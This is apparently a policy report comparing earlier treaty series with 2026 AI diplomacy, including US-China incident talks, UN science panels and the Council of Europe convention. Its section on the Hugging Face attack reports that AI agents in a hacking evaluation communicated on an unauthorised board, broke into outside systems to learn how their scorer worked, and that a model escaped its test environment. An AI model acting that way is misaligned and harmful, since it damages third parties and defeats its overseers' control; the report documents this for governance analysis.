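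Taken together, the pledges have become stronger. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By late 2025, it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. However, part of the latest improvement came from a change in method, and the projection under policies already in place was about 2.8°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would also have lowered emissions without any agreement.

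The climate agreements partly support the idea that demanding more of countries reduces participation. The Kyoto Protocol had binding targets but left out the largest emitters, and the Paris Agreement brought them in by letting each country choose its own target. It is less clear that Paris was weaker overall, because a modest pledge from China can change emissions more than a strict one from Norway.

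### Nuclear tests: an argument about earthquakes

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, but small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. So the negotiators left out underground tests and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They finished in under two weeks.

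More than a hundred countries joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but France and China did not, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed. As a result, the treaty did more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit left room for most weapons development. The agreement still took sixteen years to come into force, although both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976.

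The verification dispute was about turning the size of a shock into the size of a bomb. Seismologists use a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *b* is about 0.75 for large explosions. The value of *a* depends on the rock. The ground beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the shock than that beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. If analysts set *a* too low by 0.3, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of about 380.

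The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the limit on nuclear test yields. Many seismologists disagreed, and a 1988 study for the US Congress found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The administration also wanted to measure yields with a cable in the ground near the bomb, which meant sending Americans to the Soviet test site.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by experiment. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, which included on-site measurement of the largest tests. The treaty came into force that December, two months after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

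In 1996 governments agreed to ban all nuclear explosions. The treaty has a global network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

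The 1963 and 1974 rounds fit the theory that detection limits how deep an agreement can go. Governments first banned the tests they could detect from afar, and they brought the next limit into force only after solving the measurement problem. The 1996 round shows that good detection is not enough to bring a ban into force. Some governments want to keep the option of testing, and the treaty needs ratification by 44 specific states, so any one of them can block it. Still, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests in the quarter century after 1996, so the ban may have had some effect without being in force.

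### Nuclear accidents: a quick agreement to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident more than two days later, after alarms at a Swedish power station had revealed the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force a month later.

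Under the convention, a state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also pass on what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

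Few accidents have been serious enough to test the convention. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan began sending information to the IAEA the same day, though some governments found the information slow and incomplete. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium at levels too low to harm health there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but no government reported an accident, and Russia denied that one had happened. Under the convention, the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it endangers other countries, so a country could argue that it had no duty to report.

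Governments were slower to agree on preventing accidents. In 1994 they adopted a convention on the safety of power reactors, which relies mainly on national reports and peer review. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to upgrade older reactors, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The series therefore fits the idea that steps that demand little of governments come first. The 1986 accident explains why governments agreed on warnings so quickly, since experts had written guidelines on such warnings before then without getting a treaty.

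### The five series compared

| Series | Main rounds | Time between rounds | Parties | How depth changed | Pattern it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Eight, 1947–1994; Doha unfinished | 1 to 7 years; none finished since 1994 | 23 at first, 123 by the Uruguay Round | Large cut, four small ones, three large ones | Mixed: cheap first cuts, then depth through a new method |
| Ozone | 1985, 1987, 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999, 2016 | 2 to 5 years, then 17 | A few dozen at first, later 197 | From research to phase-out | Later rounds can go deeper when compliance gets cheaper |
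| Climate | 1992, 1997, 2015 | 5 and 18 years | Nearly all; targets for developed countries; nearly all | Stricter, then self-chosen | Depth costs breadth, at least in part |
| Nuclear tests | 1963, 1974, 1996 | 11 and 22 years | Over 100; 2; 187 signatories | Stricter each time on paper | Detection limits depth; unwilling states can still block |
| Nuclear accidents | 1986, 1994, 2015 | 8 and 21 years | Over 120 for the notification convention | Warnings, then peer review | Cheap steps first, after a shock |

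Later agreements usually went further than the first one in their series. The long gaps before the Paris Agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Kigali Amendment suggest that the hardest steps took the longest. But the gaps are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since governments may have had no reason to negotiate for some of that time.

### How well do they fit AI?

The fit depends on which AI duty a series stands in for.

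| Subject | Cost of compliance | Ease of detection | Key parties | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Moderate, concentrated in some industries | Easy for tariffs, hard for hidden barriers | Four large economies by the 1960s | Slow |
| Ozone | Fell quickly | Fairly easy: few producers, air samples | A few producer countries | Made compliance easier |
| Climate | High, falling in some sectors | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Around ten large emitters | Made compliance easier |
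| Nuclear tests | High for states still designing weapons | Easy in the air, hard for small underground tests | Three at first, later the 44 named states | Made detection easier |
| Nuclear accidents | Low | Easy for large releases | About 30 countries with reactors | Slow |
| AI: comparing test methods | Low | Easy | Ten network members, plus China | Fast: tests go out of date |
| AI: incident reports | Low to moderate | Hard | US and China first | Fast: new kinds of incident |
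| AI: limit on training compute | High | Hard for small sites | US and China | Fast: makes a fixed limit weaker |

A compute limit most resembles the 150-kiloton threshold. Two governments matter most, the cost is high, and both rules limit something inspectors can measure as a proxy for the danger itself. But a fixed compute limit would mean almost nothing after sixteen years of better algorithms, whereas the physics of a 150-kiloton explosion stayed the same for sixteen years while seismology improved. The 1988 experiment is still a useful example because two rivals who distrusted each other's measurements allowed a visit before they had a working treaty.

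The series of ozone agreements is the most encouraging, but it is probably the worst fit for a compute limit. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could provide both. AI developers want capability, which is what a compute limit is meant to restrain. The ozone agreements would be a better guide if researchers found a way to get most of the benefits from models that are easier to control. One helpful similarity is that a few companies make nearly all chips, as was the case with CFCs.

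The nuclear accident convention has a similar purpose to an agreement on AI incident reporting and places a similarly small burden on governments. But nuclear accidents are harder to hide. The Soviet Union could not hide a radioactive cloud from Sweden, and any government that stays silent about the next accident risks being found out in the same way. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's systems, it leaves no similar trace of the country or company it came from. An AI convention would therefore have to rely much more on honest reporting.

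Climate pledges most resemble the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. Each party sets its own target, publishes it and may revise it, and many pledges and frameworks were late. Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge should go further than the last, but the Seoul commitments contain no such rule.

Early trade talks suggest that the testing network probably does not need perfectly comparable scores before its members can agree on something more demanding. Bown and Irwin point out that countries had no common list of products before 1950, and that the main trading economies adopted a shared one only in 1988. Until then nobody could properly compare average tariffs between countries, but governments still cut them.

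Gilligan points out that trade agreements also had the advantage that countries could reserve their lowest tariffs for members, whereas protecting the ozone layer benefits every country. Governments can similarly withhold access to test results from outsiders, but a state could benefit from the safety gained from a compute limit without joining. Members would need some other way to make joining worthwhile, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with trade restrictions.

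### The risk of choosing convenient cases

Weak agreements can grow stronger, as those on ozone did, but they can also stay weak. A 1972 convention banned biological weapons without any means of checking compliance. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. People mention this case less often as a model, presumably because it didn't work, but it may be at least as relevant to AI as ozone, since small laboratories with legitimate uses are hard to inspect.

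Famous series of agreements also tend to be ones that lasted. The International Trade Organization and the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy both failed before a second round. A list of series with several rounds leaves out such failures, so it makes first agreements look easier to reach than they were.

The dates chosen for a series can change how its progress looks. The United States had been signing bilateral trade agreements since 1934, and by the GATT's first round in 1947 these had cut the tariffs they covered from an average of 48 percent to 32 percent. The 1947 round looks like a bold beginning if the series starts that year, but like a later step that built on more than a decade of practice if it starts in 1934. The ozone series likewise looks much faster if it ends in 1992 than if it includes Kigali.

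Five series are too few to separate the effects of the four features in the table above, because costs, detection, key parties and technology all differ at once. Studies of many agreements reduce that problem. Bearce and colleagues report that the few studies comparing agreements at the time of their creation found little sign that broader ones were shallower, and that one sample showed the reverse. But those studies include only agreements that governments signed. A better test would choose the subjects in advance, such as every weapon and pollutant that governments tried to restrict after 1945, and include the failed negotiations.

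## What has moved AI agreements forward, and what has held them up?

Accidents and better measurements moved earlier series of agreements forward. People who explain the AI rounds cite similar causes, along with changes of government, US-China rivalry and the number of forums. Such explanations are easy to make up afterwards, so it helps to check them against the dates of events. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 is the best test case because so much happened in the months before it.

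| 2026 | Alarm or dispute | US-China step on AI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic publishes test results for Mythos Preview | |
| 14–19 May | | Both governments announce talks |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models | |
| 20 September | | US proposes an alert system |
| 22 September | Trump rejects AI regulation at the UN | |
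| 25–26 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Both governments publish the agreement on a channel |
| 16 November | US restricts remote access to advanced chips | |
| 19–20 November | | Presidents meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on military AI |

### Shocks: the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Attackers broke into it between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

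The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

No person had ordered the attack, and OpenAI took about a week to recognise it as its own. The attack may not be the reason the incident channel was created, even though such channels are meant for cases like this.

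But the attack cannot have led to the talks, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had already announced them in Beijing on 14 May (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Officials had quietly explored an emergency channel even before that trip, so the idea of a channel also predates the attack.

Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm before the Beijing trip, although there had been no accident. In April, Anthropic published an assessment of the model but declined to release Mythos itself. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). It found nearly 300 in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found roughly 20. Both governments depend on such software.

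The attack may still have changed what the talks were about. In May, Bessent's stated aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By September, he was also raising concerns about agents that nobody can control, the risk the attack had demonstrated. Chinese officials were paying attention to similar risks. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, noted that China's cyberspace regulator had called on 1 September for vigilance over models that escape their test environments. Later that month, a Chinese standards committee opened a consultation on developing agents securely.

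Other incidents could have had the same effect. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentioned that an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian government health data portal. The sentence about the channel in each government's September text doesn't refer to any particular incident. The dates support, at most, the claim that the attack helped turn an idea from the spring into a formal proposal.

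Shocks alone were not enough to bring a deeper agreement in November than in September. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them had again escaped its test environment. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of unexpected behaviour. Two months later, the channel still had no public rules. By contrast, the Chernobyl accident led to a convention with defined duties within five months.

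One difference is that Chernobyl's fallout reached other countries and gave them a grievance. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the July attack gave China reason to worry but no grounds to demand anything. The breach in Australia did cross a border, but the two countries involved are allies.

### Shared assessments: two scientific reports

Governments that disagree about whether a risk exists are unlikely to agree on limiting it. Measurements of the ozone hole helped remove this obstacle in the 1980s. A scientific body that all the governments trust could also remove it, and AI has two such bodies.

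The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. It is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and is meant to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The first full edition appeared just before the Paris summit, but later summit texts show little sign of its influence. The New Delhi Declaration does not name the report or use the word "safety".

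The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate covers frontier systems and AI's effects on peace, human rights and development, but it has no regulatory powers.

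The panel first met in March 2026 and had only four months to prepare for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reported that the panel's preliminary findings came out on Wednesday 1 July. The Dialogue opened the following Monday, so delegates had two full working days to read the findings. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

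The panel concluded that AI is advancing faster than scientists can understand it or governments can adapt. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also said governments face a dilemma, because by the time there is enough evidence to understand advanced AI, it may be too late for effective safeguards. It called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

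Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the two-day Dialogue (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). The General Assembly had set it up for discussion, not negotiating rules. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue appears in the sentences on AI that the United States and China published eleven weeks later.

Half a year is too short a time to judge the UN's AI panel fairly, because earlier scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity took years to gain influence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Governments won't use its work if they see it as remote from their concerns, and nobody will believe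 that work if governments influence the body too much.

The panel may also be most useful to the governments that have the least influence over frontier AI. It found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States and China have their own laboratories and testing bodies, and they hold 75 and 15 percent, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

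Anthropic's assessment of Mythos seems to have affected diplomacy more than both international reports did. It was about one model and software that governments were already running, so it was probably harder to ignore than a survey of trends. But this is a single case, and a company's assessment is weaker evidence for other governments because they must trust a firm with products to sell.

The overlap between Chinese and American concerns is another reason to doubt that missing science is the main obstacle. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from the standards committee mentioned above, names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. American developers describe much the same dangers. Zhao argues in The Indian Express that the two countries increasingly recognise the same risks but regulate them differently. Their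 shared view of the risks has so far led to very few agreed duties.

### Domestic politics: what one government can switch off

The effect of American politics is easier to see, because policy has changed several times while most other things stayed the same. Rivalry with China was intense both before and after the change of president in January 2025. But within weeks of that change, the Geneva talks with China had lapsed, and the United States had dropped its compute threshold and refused to sign at Paris.

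The pattern recurred on a smaller scale in 2026. Britain lost early access to new American models when the White House asked developers to withhold them, even though British testers were no less competent than before. Britain was due to regain access when the White House changed its mind.

Trump's public statements, however, are a poor guide to what his government will sign. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His officials had proposed the alert system to China two days before the speech, and the White House published the agreement three days after it. The next day he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

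These positions are compatible if the objection is to outside control, because a promise to talk doesn't give outsiders any control. The speech would be a better guide to the response to a treaty with inspectors.

At home the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after the state dinner for Xi. The accord is not legally enforceable. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

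The accord came after the agreement with China, so it cannot have caused that agreement. The accord also won't do much for the incident channel if the consultant Paul Triolo is right that each country first needs compulsory reporting.

#### Which comes first, the law or the promise?

Triolo's argument implies that national law should come before international promises. The record is mixed.

| Subject | International promise | Early law | Order |
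|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by developers | Bletchley, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Promise, then law |
| Incident reports | G7 code, October 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Promise, then law |
| Published safety frameworks | Seoul, May 2024 | California, 2025 | Promise, then law |
| Compute threshold | None | US order, October 2023 | Law, with no promise since |

The first two rows don't show that the promise caused the law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before Bletchley, although negotiators added most of the rules on general-purpose models later. The third row is better evidence, since lawmakers wrote into law a duty that companies had already accepted.

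Vague promises seem to need no law behind them, but a precise duty to inform another government does, because a government can only pass on what it knows. The World Internet Conference, the China-based forum whose November report recommended joint evaluations, also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If the rest accepted an international duty to report incidents now, they would not yet have the means to carry it out.

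The same gap exists for outside oversight of training. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with continuing access to the training of new models. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao notes that their rules mainly apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, and do not require laboratories to host independent evaluators on a lasting basis. American federal law does not require this either, so a US-China agreement on such evaluators would go beyond the law of both countries.

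The Republicans suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress that takes office in January could make an American AI safety law more likely but an agreement with Beijing harder. One House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Democrats are also signalling that they will press for tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group.

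### Rivalry: talks and chip controls in the same week

On 8 September, at a bad time for AI agreements, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

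Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of the most capable models. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". When Reuters asked about this on 14 September, China's foreign ministry said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

Zhao reads that reply as a response to Amodei's framing, not a rejection of slower development as such. Amodei's essay combines slower development with measures to keep the American lead: no chip sales to China, limits on distillation, and better protection against theft of model weights. A government that hears both proposals from the same person will naturally ask which one he cares about more. Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to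 discuss AI incidents*).

The pattern recurred in November. On the 10th Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). On the 16th the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese firms had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On the 19th Xi received Trump in Shenzhen with unusual warmth and called for more coordination on AI safety.

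So disputes of this size between rivals are not enough to stop shallow agreements. The United States made its proposal twelve days after the accusations, and the Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the chip restrictions.

The two governments managed this by keeping AI separate from export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The first US-China dialogue suggests why the separation matters. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council at the time, recalls that American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls. He concluded that China would not negotiate in good faith. McGuire was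 a participant, and Chinese officials would describe the dialogue differently. George Chen, a consultant who later followed the Shenzhen talks, says that China regards the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

Countries can keep talks on testing methods and incident calls separate from their dispute over chips, because these topics have little to do with who owns the chips. They could not do the same with a limit on training compute, which directly concerns chips. China would be unlikely to agree to count its computing power for the United States while the United States was trying to reduce it.

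Export controls also give Washington a substitute for an agreement, at least while they work. They restrict China's computing power but not America's. A treaty would have to restrict both, so an American president who believes in the controls has less reason to want one. The rules of 16 November may eventually help with verification, since cloud companies can only enforce them if they know who is renting their chips, and a compute agreement would need the same information.

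American officials have also cited their country's lead as a reason to talk. In May Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was ahead, and doubted they would happen if China were ahead. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, Washington would be most comfortable negotiating before the gap closes, while Beijing would do better to wait. Amodei estimated in the spring that Chinese models would match Mythos within six to twelve months.

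Rivalry may do more damage after an agreement is reached than before. In 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the two countries could easily set up an alert system, and that the question is whether they will use it well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, and thinks the system requires only that both sides admit they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. It is plausible that they could agree to the system without such trust, but less plausible that either would believe the other's call in a crisis.

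The understanding on military AI went ahead under the same conditions. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". But TechRadar noted that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. Without monitoring, the understanding would require the two rivals to give up very little.

### Forums: more places to agree, or more places to avoid it

Governments discussed AI in at least seven international settings in 2026: the New Delhi summit, the UN Dialogue, the testing network, the OECD, APEC, the US-China talks and the Council of Europe. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive global framework. Only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones. He also cites a study that mapped 47 proposals for new AI institutions.

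In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang made one of the best-known proposals, for a World AI Cooperation Organisation provisionally based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits with developing countries. Governments that are outside the testing network and have no frontier developers may find an organisation that offers training and access more attractive than one that offers scoring guidance. The organisation would also give China a forum of its own, whereas the summits and the testing network began among Western governments and their partners.

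#### The case for many forums

When talks stall in one forum, work can continue in another. The testing network carried on after the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, and the United States agreed on a channel with China in the same week that it rejected AI regulation at the UN.

Small forums can also include the parties that matter most and leave out those that would slow the talks down. By the UN panel's figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

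Consensus rules can stall or weaken agreements. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision, and still have no treaty on them. The APEC text of November 2026 needed the agreement of 21 economies, and it only praised the forum's efforts to discuss AI.

#### The case against them

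Having many forums also makes it easy for a government to appear active by signing a declaration in one and hosting a conference in another, without taking on a duty in either. Nobody is responsible for what an earlier meeting left unfinished, which is how the Seoul promise on thresholds lapsed.

Different forums also cover different parts of the subject. The summits have covered civil uses of AI, autonomous weapons have their own talks, and the World Internet Conference report leaves out military AI. That report also defines frontier AI by its capabilities and deliberately sets no threshold for training compute, whereas the EU and California use compute to decide which models to regulate. Governments that use different definitions for several years will find it harder to agree on one later.

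Finally, every additional forum is a greater burden for small countries. A state with two officials working on AI cannot prepare properly for seven series of meetings, so it either stays away or signs texts written by others.

#### Does forum choice explain the weak commitments?

A single forum might not produce stronger AI agreements, which is some evidence that governments are not using multiple forums to escape duties. World trade had a single main forum, but its last general round stalled after 2001. The United States and China would also have to agree to any demanding rule in a single AI forum, and there is little sign that either would.

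The United States seems to decide which AI agreements to accept more by how much they demand than by who is hosting. It has refused international limits on AI wherever they have come up, but has accepted talks and voluntary methods in several places. France and India did let the thresholds lapse, but even a more determined host would have needed American support after January 2025.

Having many forums therefore seems to make it easier to lose track of promises, more than it stops them from being made. A simple remedy would be for each host to publish a list of the promises made at earlier summits and what became of each. Switzerland could do this in Geneva in 2027 without anyone else's consent.

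### Ranking the causes

| Cause | Best evidence | Check against the dates | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic politics | Geneva talks, compute threshold and British access all changed with White House policy | Fits repeatedly | Strong |
| Rivalry | Chip controls kept out of the AI talks; no compute limit | Shallow steps continued through each dispute; no deep step occurred | Strong that it spares shallow steps; moderate that it blocks deep ones |
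| Shocks | Mythos came before the May talks, and the Hugging Face attack before the alert proposal | Fits the start and subject of talks; depth did not follow | Moderate |
| Forums | Seoul promise on thresholds lapsed under new hosts | Fits, but the US government changed at the same time | Weak to moderate |
| Shared assessments | Two scientific reports | Later texts show little sign of them | Weak so far |

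Domestic politics comes first because it is the only cause that has been both present and absent, but nearly all the evidence is from the United States. Outsiders can see much less of how Chinese leaders decide, and China's reasons for not joining the Seoul texts are still unexplained.

Some of these causes act through others. Alarm about Mythos mattered because it changed minds in the White House, so the May talks are evidence that both shocks and domestic politics have an influence. A government less inclined to talk to Beijing might have responded to the same test results with export controls alone.

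The lack of a compute limit is even harder to attribute to a single cause, because rivalry, American opposition to regulation and the difficulty of finding hidden chips have all been present since January 2025. Researchers could separate their effects only if one of them disappeared while the others remained, for example if Congress passed a compute law while the chip dispute continued.

The timing of meetings between the two presidents may matter as much as any of these causes. All the US-China steps on AI in 2026 came within about a week of a meeting between Trump and Xi, and the two countries were managing a trade truce throughout the year. The White House's September fact sheet announcing the incident channel also covered tariffs, coal and tolls on international waterways (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Officials preparing a summit need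 results to announce, and a sentence on AI is easy to add. The sentence that followed the July attack came ten weeks later. A serious incident in a month with no summit planned would better test whether shocks alone can move the two governments to act.

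## Does a weak first treaty help or hinder a stronger second one?

Governments that cannot agree on detailed rules sometimes sign a general treaty first and leave the details for later. The ozone and climate agreements both began this way, with very different results. Governments might later make an AI treaty of this kind stricter, or they might go no further than the general terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first real test of this approach for AI.

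### How a framework convention works

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions, leaving detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that it normally has three kinds of clauses. The first kind sets out the objectives. The second imposes broad duties, such as to "take measures" or develop policies, which are binding even though they are vague. The third creates bodies to continue the work, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member governments meet regularly.

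Suppose an AI convention requires its parties to act against severe risks from advanced models. A government could comply by publishing a strategy. The conference of the parties might then compare national reports, find that each country tests for different dangers, and start negotiating a protocol that requires specific tests before a model is released. Each government would decide whether to join the protocol, and those that refused would still be bound only by the convention's vague duty.

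Usually, only members of a convention can join its protocols. Membership therefore lets a government take part in later negotiations and makes it harder for other governments to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue.

A convention can also contain detailed rules on whatever its parties have already settled. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has detailed rules on transport, but its parties postponed the question of who pays for damage until a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas call this kind of treaty a hybrid.

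A protocol can come long after the convention it builds on. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity came into force in 1993, its protocol on genetically modified organisms in 2003, and its protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources in 2014.

### The case for an AI convention

Villalobos and Maas think that without a shared treaty, governments may end up with two rival ones. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with few restrictions on their own developers. China might lead countries that feel excluded into a separate agreement on sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. A single convention could include general duties on both subjects and leave the details to protocols.

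They also argue that vagueness has advantages while nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do. Treaties among many states are hard to amend, so detailed rules from a rushed negotiation could stay in place for decades. General duties set a minimum, and ambitious governments can go further at home.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments will do only the minimum, and that others may ratify the convention but refuse every protocol. They draw on the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who points out that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, so the protocol negotiations begin with the same disagreement. Ten years is also a long time given how quickly AI changes.

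They propose combining general duties on disputed subjects with detailed, verifiable ones where states already agree. They believe this common ground could include some prohibitions, such as bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, may pursue aims their developers did not intend, or could be very easily misused.

This is the least convincing part of their case. Much of their evidence for common ground is two UN resolutions supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words while opposing any limit on its companies. The United States led one of the resolutions in 2024, then rejected international control of AI in 2026. Developers now compete to build agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on long-range planning would probably be one of the hardest duties to agree on.

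Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have made a more specific proposal for a convention. As Villalobos and Maas describe it, the convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce severe global risks, and make sure that decisions about AI's future are legitimate and effective. The proposal also includes a protocol on global public safety and security risks from AI.

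An advantage of proposing the convention and the protocol together is that governments would know the second step before they signed the first. But a government that mainly wanted the benefits could still decline the safety protocol. Villalobos and Maas suggest making some AI-related benefits conditional on compliance with the treaty, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian technology. For the CIGI plan, that would mean making the benefits conditional on the protocol as well as the convention.

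### How negotiators narrowed the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to study a possible AI treaty, and a successor committee finished the text in March 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct how the negotiators gave up depth to attract more countries.

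The European Commission and many EU governments accepted a less demanding text to attract more signatories, which was easy for them because the EU's own AI Act would be stricter. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility.

| Subject | Stronger option and its supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered unless a state opts out (European Commission) | US, Canada, Japan, UK | Each state chooses how to deal with them |
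| National security | Covered (US) | EU member states | Exempt |
| Research and development | Clear duties from the design stage (civil society groups) | Most governments | Covers the whole life of a system, but with flexible duties |

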